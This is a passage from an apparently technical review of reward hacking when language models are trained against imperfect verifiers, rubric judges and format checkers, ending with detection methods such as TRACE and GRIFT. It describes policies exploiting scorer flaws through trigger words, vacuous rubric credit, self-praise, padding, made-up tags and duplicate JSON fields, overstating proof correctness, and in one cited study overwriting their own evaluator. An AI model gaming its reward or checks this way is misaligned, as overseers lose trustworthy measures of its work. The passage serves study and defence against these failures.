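Average rewards explain the result at 50% better than conditional advantage does. A wrong output with "python" now receives 0.5 on average, so ordinary working receives more once it is right more than half the time. When the trigger is always rewarded, ordinary working can never receive a higher average reward. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, so making the false reward less reliable does not change it.

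Some triggers are too hard for the policy to produce. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted any output within a certain length range. In most settings the policy didn't learn to hit the range, and the checker accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout. The easiest target was about 300 tokens, roughly what a policy writes after training on a correct checker. In another run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so it trained as if the checker had no error.

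Egashira and colleagues wrote each error into a rule for simple arithmetic, so applying their results to neural scorers is an inference. A neural verifier has many weaknesses at once, and some affect only certain questions. The lone-bracket case is still consistent with initial frequency playing a role, since the verifier often accepted a lone bracket but the policy almost never wrote one and did not exploit the error.

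In a comparison of judges that Gupta and Joshi report from *VerifyBench* (2026), training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the test answers were correct, 81% accuracy corresponds to J = 0.62, and random errors at that rate should only have slowed training. This suggests that the judges' errors were partly systematic.

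### Errors that apply to one problem only

"Python" earned the false reward on every problem, so one habit was enough to exploit it. A weak unit test may also accept a particular wrong program every time the policy writes it, but that program is useless on the next problem.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect training on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version of MBPP adds about 105 tests per problem. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, Zhang trained five policies on the original tests and five on the added tests.

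The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, policies trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points better than those trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow significantly (14.5% to 15.2%), nor did it grow in two other model families, even in runs of 800 updates.

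The policy had opportunities to learn from these errors. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. In Zhang's audit, 48% of the false positives were incorrect programs, while many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong output on 9 of the 11 tasks where false positives were most persistent. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit. However, these were small models on short tasks, and a more capable policy might find a weakness that many tests share.

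Each wrong reference answer also affects only one problem. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that models trained on labels that were all wrong scored 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data, and that improved algorithms did no better than basic GRPO. Some researchers had claimed that such algorithms could learn almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones, but the supposedly wrong labels had included correct ones, which Zhu and Kang removed. When models had to turn questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

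This seems to contradict the run that lost only 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that match the model's own errors. However, the measured losses may be fairly close. In Gupta and Joshi's account of Zhu and Kang's results, the average loss over five benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. Linear interpolation gives a loss of about 4.3 points at 40%. This comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, but part of the disagreement may be over whether a four-point loss is small.

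The run with 100% wrong labels also doesn't fit the random-error model. A scorer that uses only wrong references rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and accuracy should fall to zero. Instead, accuracy ended about ten points below clean training, possibly because each label rewards a different mistake and the policy finds no single mistake that earns reward on every problem. The policy can still learn useful skills that the labels don't affect, such as how to finish a solution and present an answer.

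### When a useless reward seems to work

If a policy can improve when trained on wrong labels, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that its scorer is good. For example, Gupta and Joshi report that *Spurious Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about correctness (J = 0). The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest.

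*Spurious Rewards* attributes Qwen2.5-Math's gain to clipping, which limits how much each update can change the policy. In this account, clipping favours outputs the policy was already likely to produce, even when the rewards are random. The model often reasons by writing code, which helps it on mathematics, and training made it do so more often.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH500 problems when shown only the first 60% of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a new benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the policy recall answers it had memorised.

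*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the clipping account, calculating that clipping has too small an effect to matter. It also reports gains from random rewards on strong models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model too, though only on two types of task. That model almost never wrote code on those tasks, before or after training, so a habit of reasoning in code can't explain its gains. Memorisation is the best-supported explanation for the size of the gains on MATH500, but it does not obviously explain the gains in models outside the Qwen family.

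Most research on reward hacking in mathematics uses Qwen models, including 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy. When one of these models improves on an old benchmark, the scorer may have contributed little to the gain. Comparing two scorers on the same model is safer, and a run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs without a scorer.

Relying on one model family also makes it hard to know how general the failures are. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a noise level that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. In another experiment in the review, two Qwen models learned to hack after seeing a few examples of hacking, while Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all. The main results on systematic errors depend less on Qwen, since Egashira and colleagues saw the same collapse in 7B and 32B OLMo models. Contamination is also unlikely to have caused that collapse, because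 the arithmetic problems were newly generated and memorised answers would have raised accuracy.

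## What happens with proofs, code and other structured outputs?

When developers want sound solutions, a flawed argument that reaches the correct answer is a false positive, and checking the answer cannot detect it. Most proofs have no final answer to check, and the tests and format checks for programs, database queries and tool calls rarely cover everything developers want.

### Correct answers without a derivation

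In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, rewarding it only for correct answers. Four annotators then examined the model's solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. They sorted the flaws in solutions with correct answers into six types.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
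| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

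A *Miracle Step* is a jump to the correct answer, or to a correct intermediate result, with no valid derivation. In one problem, the policy had to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs, found that both failed, and then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without showing where it came from. It checked this pair only at n = 1 before giving it as the solution.

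Mang and colleagues tested whether the model already had access to such answers by making it answer without any working and collecting its 64 most probable replies. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Answers in the AIME contest are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor but call the link correlational. If the probe covered only the 21 Miracle Steps in the table, the 20-point difference is about four problems.

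More capable models also reach correct answers by shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) attributes between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from various frontier models to guessing, numerical search or similar methods. Some of these may be valid solutions that the evaluators considered inappropriate. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested numbers near 200,162, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The paper counts this as a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. But the matching product proves the answer, since every integer has only one prime factorisation, so a scorer trained on such labels would penalise valid solutions.

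### A rubric for every problem

To reward the reasoning as well, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of flaw. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10, and they trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to predict these scores. The predicted score replaced the correctness reward.

The new policy produced 50 Miracle Steps, 71% fewer than the 175 from the policy trained on answers. It also had fewer neglected preconditions (113 compared with 232) but more irrelevant errors (118 compared with 67). Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in irrelevant errors to longer derivations, which have more opportunities for small mistakes.

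Mang and colleagues' most striking result is harder to interpret. They sampled 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one had the correct answer and reasoning that Gemini graded as sound. The share of problems solved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This measure has the same weakness as best-of-n, because one wrong approval by Gemini is enough to count a problem as solved. If Gemini wrongly approved 5% of flawed solutions and a policy produced 50 flawed solutions with the correct answer, at least one would pass 92% of the time. Their manual checks found that Gemini's grading did not favour the rubric-trained policy, but the absolute figures may still be too high for both policies.

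The rubric-trained policy also wrote longer solutions. Mang and colleagues argue that this was not reward hacking, because longer responses were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But that correlation doesn't rule out reward hacking. Hard problems tend to elicit longer responses and more mistakes, and the correlation doesn't show whether the scorer gave long responses higher scores. The run also lasted only 200 steps, with responses capped at 4,096 tokens.

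### When responses grow until accuracy collapses

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for longer and allowed responses twice as long. GPT-OSS-20B, the rubric judge, compared each response with a reference solution and scored it 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor problems or 1 for fully correct reasoning.

When this score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, rose from 32.8% to 44.0% in 300 steps. The responses then became much longer and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0. By then, the policy was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

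Tan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which GRPO reinforces long, wrong responses that the judge overrates, and the policy then produces more of them. Their human evaluation fits this account. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 91.2% of 500 responses from the untrained model. Agreement was 94.6% on the 332 responses with correct answers, which implies about 85% on the 168 with wrong answers, the ones it was most important for the reward to discourage.

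Multiplying the rubric score by the correctness reward prevents wrong answers from earning anything. This avoided the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, hardly above the 46.3% from correctness alone. Tan and colleagues' method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), keeps the two rewards separate until after normalisation:

A_total = A_out + A_proc.

A_out is the usual GRPO advantage for the correctness reward, computed over the whole group. A_proc is the advantage for the rubric score, with the mean and standard deviation taken over correct responses only. A_proc is zero for wrong responses, and for every response if the group has fewer than two correct ones.

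The table works this out for a group of four, with invented scores.

| Response | Rubric score | Advantage, rubric only | Advantage, product | Advantage, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and rigorous | 1.0 | +0.90 | +1.51 | +2 |
| Correct but untidy | 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, long and plausible | 1.0 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | −1.51 | −0.90 | −1 |

When the rubric alone determines the reward, the update reinforces the long wrong response and discourages the untidy correct one. Under PAPO, a wrong response cannot benefit from its rubric score.

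PAPO reached 51.3%, while training on correctness alone peaked at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by the end. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of groups in which all responses received the same reward. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% with correctness alone, but stayed near 44% under PAPO.

The paper offers a similar explanation for the product's weak result, but it can't be right. If every response in a group is correct, the product equals the rubric score, so the product and PAPO give identical advantages. The two methods differ only in groups that contain both correct and wrong responses. In the example, PAPO separates the advantages of the two correct responses by 2, while the product separates them by only 1.21 because the gap between correct and wrong responses inflates the standard deviation.

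A variant that normalised the rubric scores separately but over the whole group, counting wrong responses as 0, reached 49.6%. Most of PAPO's gain over the product therefore came from normalising separately, and the rest came from leaving wrong responses out of that normalisation.

PAPO still needs a meaningful process score. When Tan and colleagues replaced the rubric score with response length, accuracy rose to 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. When they normalised length over the whole group instead of only the correct responses, accuracy fell to 1.7%. The restriction to correct responses limited the damage from a bad score but did not prevent it.

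### Grading proofs

PAPO's correctness reward needs a reference answer, which a proof usually lacks. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, then used its grades to train a second model, the generator, to write them.

Models wrote solutions to 17,503 competition problems that required proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grading model, or verifier, learned through reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then score it. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it follows the required format.

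This reward doesn't depend on whether the listed faults are real. The verifier can earn full reward on a proof that deserves 0 by inventing a fault and giving a score of 0. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to rate the verifier's analyses on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained equally accurate. But these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training, so part of the rise may come from the verifier exploiting it.

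The generator is also tempted to overstate its success: when it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore included the self-assessment in the reward. With s now standing for the verifier's score, s′ for the generator's own score and m for the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, the reward is

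R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator earns up to 0.24 for admitting that the proof fails and nothing for claiming full marks. Now suppose the verifier would give a flawed proof full marks with probability q, and that m is always 1. Claiming full marks then earns q on average, and admitting the flaw earns 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). The false claim earns more only if q is above 0.5. But both rewards rise with q, so training still favours proofs whose flaws the verifier misses.

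As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues automated most of the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports faults m times, and a majority decides whether it is valid.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
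4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof receives a 1. Experts label the remaining proofs, or the researchers discard them.

The verifier then trains on these labels, the next generator starts from the updated verifier, and the cycle repeats. In the last two rounds, the automated process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

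Repeated analysis works well on flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis finds a flaw with probability 0.2, 16 independent analyses all miss it only 2.8% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, a proof with only that kind of flaw is labelled 1 however many analyses the verifier writes, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

Expert grading of the final system suggests that such blind spots were not overwhelming. For each of 24 problems from three contests, the system repeatedly refined a pool of proofs and kept those with the highest verification scores. Such strong selection would tend to favor proofs that exploit flaws in the scoring. Mathematicians who graded the top proofs found 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, including 5 of 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the system did not fully solve a problem,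 it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used an existing model, GPT-OSS-20B, to grade proofs written by a 4-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. Each scheme awards points for particular intermediate results, lists claims that deserve no credit, and caps the score for certain omissions. One scheme gives 4 points for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic.

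Under GRPO without a KL penalty, the training reward and the scores on two proof benchmarks rose together, which is evidence against a collapse like the one in the PAPO experiment. It is weaker evidence that the proofs are sound if language models also grade the benchmarks, since those graders may make the same mistakes as the training grader. Having mathematicians grade proofs from several stages of training would be a better test, but such audits are rare. The expert grades for DeepSeekMath-V2 cover only the finished system.

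### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

Most of the detailed evidence on rubric judges comes from other subjects. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models was the oracle scorer.

Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each criterion by its importance in the rubric.

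| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising share does not show that the policy was exploiting the judge more often, because the share can also rise when real improvement slows. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the share rises from 39% to 65% with the same number of errors. The reward curves are better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

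Mahmoud and colleagues grouped 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the response did not state, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related concept or a general match in topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors, but in almost the same proportions.

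Two other studies describe similar behaviour. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for high scores on a criterion when the response lacks the information or action it requires. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy's responses increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still score them highly.

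A more accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this more directly by having one judge score the same clinical answers against two sets of criteria. Training raised scores on the coverage criteria and lowered them on the criteria written by physicians. When asked about a baby with a fever, the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. If a rubric adds points for each thing a response includes and rarely subtracts any, a longer response has more chances to earn points, much as a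 longer solution does when a PRM's step scores are summed.

### How soon does a policy find a bias?

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge. Their reward was

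J_biased = J_unbiased + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, medical answers and following instructions. Hacking began when both the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses and the gap between the two rewards passed set thresholds.

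Hacking began in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. The table shows the four instruction-following runs. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 steps; a value below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful ones. The last column shows how often the untrained model produced the feature when asked.

| Rewarded feature | Start of hacking | Odds ratio | Success on request |
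|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 100% |
| Particular format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 66% |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 95% |
| Blessings | Never | – | 99% |

Across the six runs with hacking, the hacking mostly started later when the odds ratio was lower, though with so few runs the relationship is only suggestive. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the legitimate reward also reinforces features that accompany good responses, as it seemed to do with Egashira and colleagues' phrase triggers.

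The model could write blessings almost perfectly on request, but it never learned to exploit them in the instruction-following setting. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that blessings were too rare there for the model to discover the exploit, although it might have done so in a longer run. The format bias spread more slowly than the others once hacking had begun, probably because the model often failed to produce the format correctly.

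These step counts depend on the size of the artificial bonus, so they don't predict how quickly a policy would exploit a real judge. Still, training with the self-praise bonus substantially lowered the model's HealthBench score, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the unbiased judge raised it to 47.4.

### Good reasoning attached to a failing program

Tests can reject many failing programs directly, but developers may still add a learned reward for the reasoning that precedes the program. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for this purpose on pairs of explanations. They had a language model improve or damage an explanation's factual accuracy, logic or coherence, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version.

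Fan and colleagues warn that adding this score to the reward for passing tests lets the policy raise its total reward without improving the program. The reasoning score lies between 0 and 1, and passing the tests earns 1, so a failing program can never score higher than a passing one. The risk comes from comparisons among failing programs. Suppose one program passes with a reasoning score of 0.2, while three fail with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Under GRPO, the two failing programs that scored 0.9 for reasoning each receive an advantage of +0.31, even though they failed the tests. If all four fail, the reasoning score alone determines the update.

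Fan and colleagues avoid this by counting the reasoning score only when the program passes every test. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the total is

R = R_out + 1[R_out = 1] · R_proc,

where R_out is the test result, R_proc is the reasoning score and the bracketed term is 1 only for a passing program. In the example, all three failing programs now receive −0.58.

Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct this way raised its average on code benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% when the reward covered only tests and format. On Fan and colleagues' own test, the scorer picked the better explanation in only 62.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So a weak scorer can still be useful if it only ranks programs that already pass. But the policy could learn to attach persuasive but irrelevant explanations to those programs.

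Some requirements for code, such as whether a web page looks good, have no test. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write pages in React, a JavaScript library, with a reward that combines compiler and style checks with language-model judges. The evaluation uses a different judge from those in the training reward. It also uses a visual judge that receives only the rendered pages and the request, so comments or other text in the source code can't influence its verdict.

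Code-like formatting can also raise a learned score when the task involves no code. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a policy trained on GSM8K against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge learned to output excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early.

### Bugs in the programs that check format

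Checkers without learned components have exploitable errors too. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, JSON tool calls and short programs, and tested them on generated mistakes. One mistake was to repeat a field in a JSON record. For example, an email request might list two recipients under the same field name, first a wrong address and then the correct one. If the checker's parser keeps the last value, the checker checks only the correct address, but other software might keep the first and send the email to the wrong person.

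Ray added checks to the tool-call program one at a time.

| Check added | Wrong tool calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| Tool name is correct | 74.8% |
| Field values are correct | 37.4% |
| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No repeated fields | 12.4% |
| Output is one JSON object and nothing else | 0% |

These percentages depend on how Ray built the test set, which covers eight kinds of mistake. Most of the drops are close to one eighth, so the eight kinds appear in roughly equal numbers. The table therefore shows which checks catch which mistakes, but not how often a policy would make them.

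A faulty code checker accepted 55% of wrong submissions, including some that printed the expected result instead of returning it. Requiring the correct return value reduced that share to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

Bugs like these are easier to repair than a learned scorer's errors. A developer can state exactly what triggers the bug, add a few lines of code and confirm that the checker now rejects every repeated field. Retraining a language-model judge on examples doesn't guarantee that it will reject every instance of an exploit. But until someone fixes the bug, it may be as exploitable as the "python" trigger.

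Ray used a simple search over prepared responses instead of training a language model. The search found a tool-call exploit within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials, but a real policy would first have to generate an exploit itself. Repeated fields are probably rare in ordinary model output, and extra text around a JSON object is probably much more common.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* trained a 500-million-parameter language model to rewrite sequences of digits by fixed rules. The checker gave correct outputs and certain wrong ones the same reward. Under GRPO, the reward rose while correctness fell. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the outputs were hacks, so the experiment shows that training can amplify such an exploit, not that a policy would discover it.

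There is less evidence on database queries. Checking a query by running it can miss an error, just as checking only a final answer can. If every customer in a test database had placed an order in 2024, a query meant to find customers who ordered that year would return the right rows even if it omitted the date. Zhu and Kang's experiment with database queries was about mistakes in human annotations, so it does not show whether a policy would exploit this weakness. For tool calls, *Gaia2* provides more direct evidence than Ray's tests, because its agent learned an exploit during training, which was to fill its actions with meaningless code.

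## How can hacking be recognised during training?

The direct way to tell a hacked run from a successful one is to score a sample of current outputs with an oracle scorer at each checkpoint and plot the result beside the training reward. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, and the two curves separated near iteration 450. On 1,000 examples that humans had also labelled, GPT-4o's labels had an F1 score of 0.98, which means that both precision and recall were high.

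### How large a gap means something?

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 outputs at the start of training. The verifier accepts 700 and the oracle accepts 670, a gap of 3.0 points. If the two scorers had marked different samples, the 95% margin would be ±4.1 points, and the gap could be chance. If they marked the same outputs, only their disagreements add noise. Let b be the number of outputs that only the verifier accepts, c the number that only the oracle accepts, and n the size of the sample. The standard error of the gap is

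√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 50 and c = 20, this is 0.83 points, so the gap is 3.0 ± 1.6.

That gap is real, but it reflects the verifier's ordinary errors rather than hacking, because training has not yet changed anything. Growth in the gap during training is the warning sign of hacking. If the true gap stays the same, the difference between two such audits has a standard error of 1.2 points, so growth of less than about 2.3 points may be chance. A developer who compares 20 later checkpoints with the first needs a threshold of about 3.5 points to keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%.

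These margins assume that each output comes from a different problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight solutions to the same problem. If disagreements with the oracle were as strongly correlated, 1,000 outputs from 125 problems would carry about as much information as 212 independent ones, and the threshold of 2.3 points would rise to 5.0.

The gap can also shrink while the verifier gets worse. If p is the policy's accuracy, the gap equals (1 − p)ρ⁺ − pρ⁻, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the false-positive and false-negative rates. With p = 0.3, ρ⁺ = 0.10 and ρ⁻ = 0.05, the gap is 5.5 points. If accuracy then rises to 0.6 and the false-positive rate doubles to 0.20, the gap falls to 5.0 points. An audit should therefore track the two error rates separately.

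Rare exploits are easy to miss. If one output in a thousand contains an exploit, a random audit of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of including none. Auditing only high-scoring outputs helps, since training reinforces those. Wang, Hao and colleagues audited high-scoring outputs to date the start of hacking in their runs with artificial judge biases. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for the reward gap and the frequency of the feature the judge favoured, then used the most common estimate. The estimates ranged only from step 478 to 492 for self-praise, but from 301 to 443 for the format bias, so the estimated start of hacking depends partly on the thresholds chosen. They also knew which feature to count, which a developer with a real judge does not.

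How often to audit depends on how fast hacking spreads. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy gradually exploited a logic checker, and its proxy reward diverged from the true reward between about steps 250 and 500, which audits every 100 steps would show. In another, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs. Cheng and colleagues' mixed-reward run collapsed only five updates after the first repetitive responses passed the answer check. A later clean audit also does not prove that the danger has passed. In a study where policies could overwrite their own evaluator, early hacking attempts failed and became less common, but hacking then returned and succeeded.

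### Cheap signs

Statistics that need no second scorer can be computed at every update. The table shows how four of them apply to exploits from earlier experiments. Most entries are inferred from what the outputs looked like.

| Sign | Exploits it would catch | Exploits it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in length | Empty replies, lone opening sentences, padding with empty steps | "Certainly" in front of normal working |
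| Sudden change in step count | Padding, or a whole solution written as one step | A false assumption inside an ordinary step |
| Jump in KL divergence | A switch to one fixed reply, such as "Thought process:" | An exploit that appears in few outputs |
| Fall in output diversity | The same sentence for every problem | Fluent wrong solutions that differ between problems |

The entry on rare exploits follows from the definition of KL divergence. If an exploit goes from 0.1% of outputs to 5% and nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.15 nats, which would be easy to miss amid the divergence from ordinary training.

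All four signs can also appear without hacking. Policies often write longer solutions as they learn to reason, and their outputs become more alike as they settle on methods that work. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained one policy on problems with a loophole and another on problems without it, and length and KL divergence changed in similar ways in both runs. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared hacked and honest responses from the same stage of training on mathematics. The hacked responses were longer on average at step 5 (299 words against 288) but shorter at step 10 (282 against 292).

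Signs that are easy to monitor, such as changes in the length or variety of solutions, reveal collapse quickly. But a policy that still writes varied solutions of normal length can also be hacking the reward model, so these signs are best used to trigger an audit.

### Rewards that arrive too early

Both of these studies looked for hacks hidden behind plausible reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that a policy exploits a loophole when that is easier than solving the problem, so it should be able to earn the reward before doing much of its written reasoning. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), cuts the reasoning off at several points and forces an answer at each. In mathematics, the policy gives five answers per cut. TRACE plots their average proxy reward against the share of reasoning kept, and the score is the area under that curve. Two invented responses illustrate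 the calculation.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Hacked response | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

A response counts as a hack if its area exceeds the average for the policy before training.

The researchers planted two loopholes in a mathematics dataset. One put the correct answer in front of the question, disguised as a problem number. The other made the checker accept any negative number, and some policies learned to solve the problem normally and then add a minus sign. In programming tasks, the prompt contained the solution, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". The researchers gave the policy a wrong hint or removed the checker's flaw, and labelled responses that then failed as hacks.

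The baseline used a language model to read the reasoning and judge whether it was genuine. The model used for mathematics had 72 billion parameters and the one for code had 32 billion, far more than most of the policies. In a test on one policy trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of almost 1.0 in mathematics, while the baseline reached about 0.7. In code, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the baseline stayed below 0.1. When only part of the training data had a loophole, TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8 in mathematics.

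None of these loopholes came from a neural scorer. The paper's "reward-model loophole" is a flaw written into a rule. TRACE would probably work on a verifier that accepts a lone bracket, because the policy could give the bracket wherever its reasoning was cut off. It fits a PRM less well, since cutting a solution removes steps that the PRM is supposed to score. TRACE also needs some reasoning to cut, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to leave out one small coding policy that had stopped writing any. It therefore would not apply to a policy that writes only "Thought process:", though a length check would catch that policy.

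An early answer is not always a sign of hacking. A policy may know the answer and keep writing, or guess correctly from a short list of options. If training makes a policy generally write more than it needs to, its score rises on all problems. The researchers suggest measuring this inflation on problems known to have no loophole.

They also used TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. They split responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the problem numbers as the leak, but the prompt had already told it that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment shows that the scores separated the two kinds of response, but not that the model could have found the loophole unaided.

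### Fingerprints from gradients

Wang, Pham and colleagues look at how a response would change the model that wrote it. Their method, GRIFT, works in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient that would make the response more likely, using small added sets of parameters in the five layers that transform the text's internal representation most.
2. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
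3. Divide the fingerprints of many responses into two clusters.
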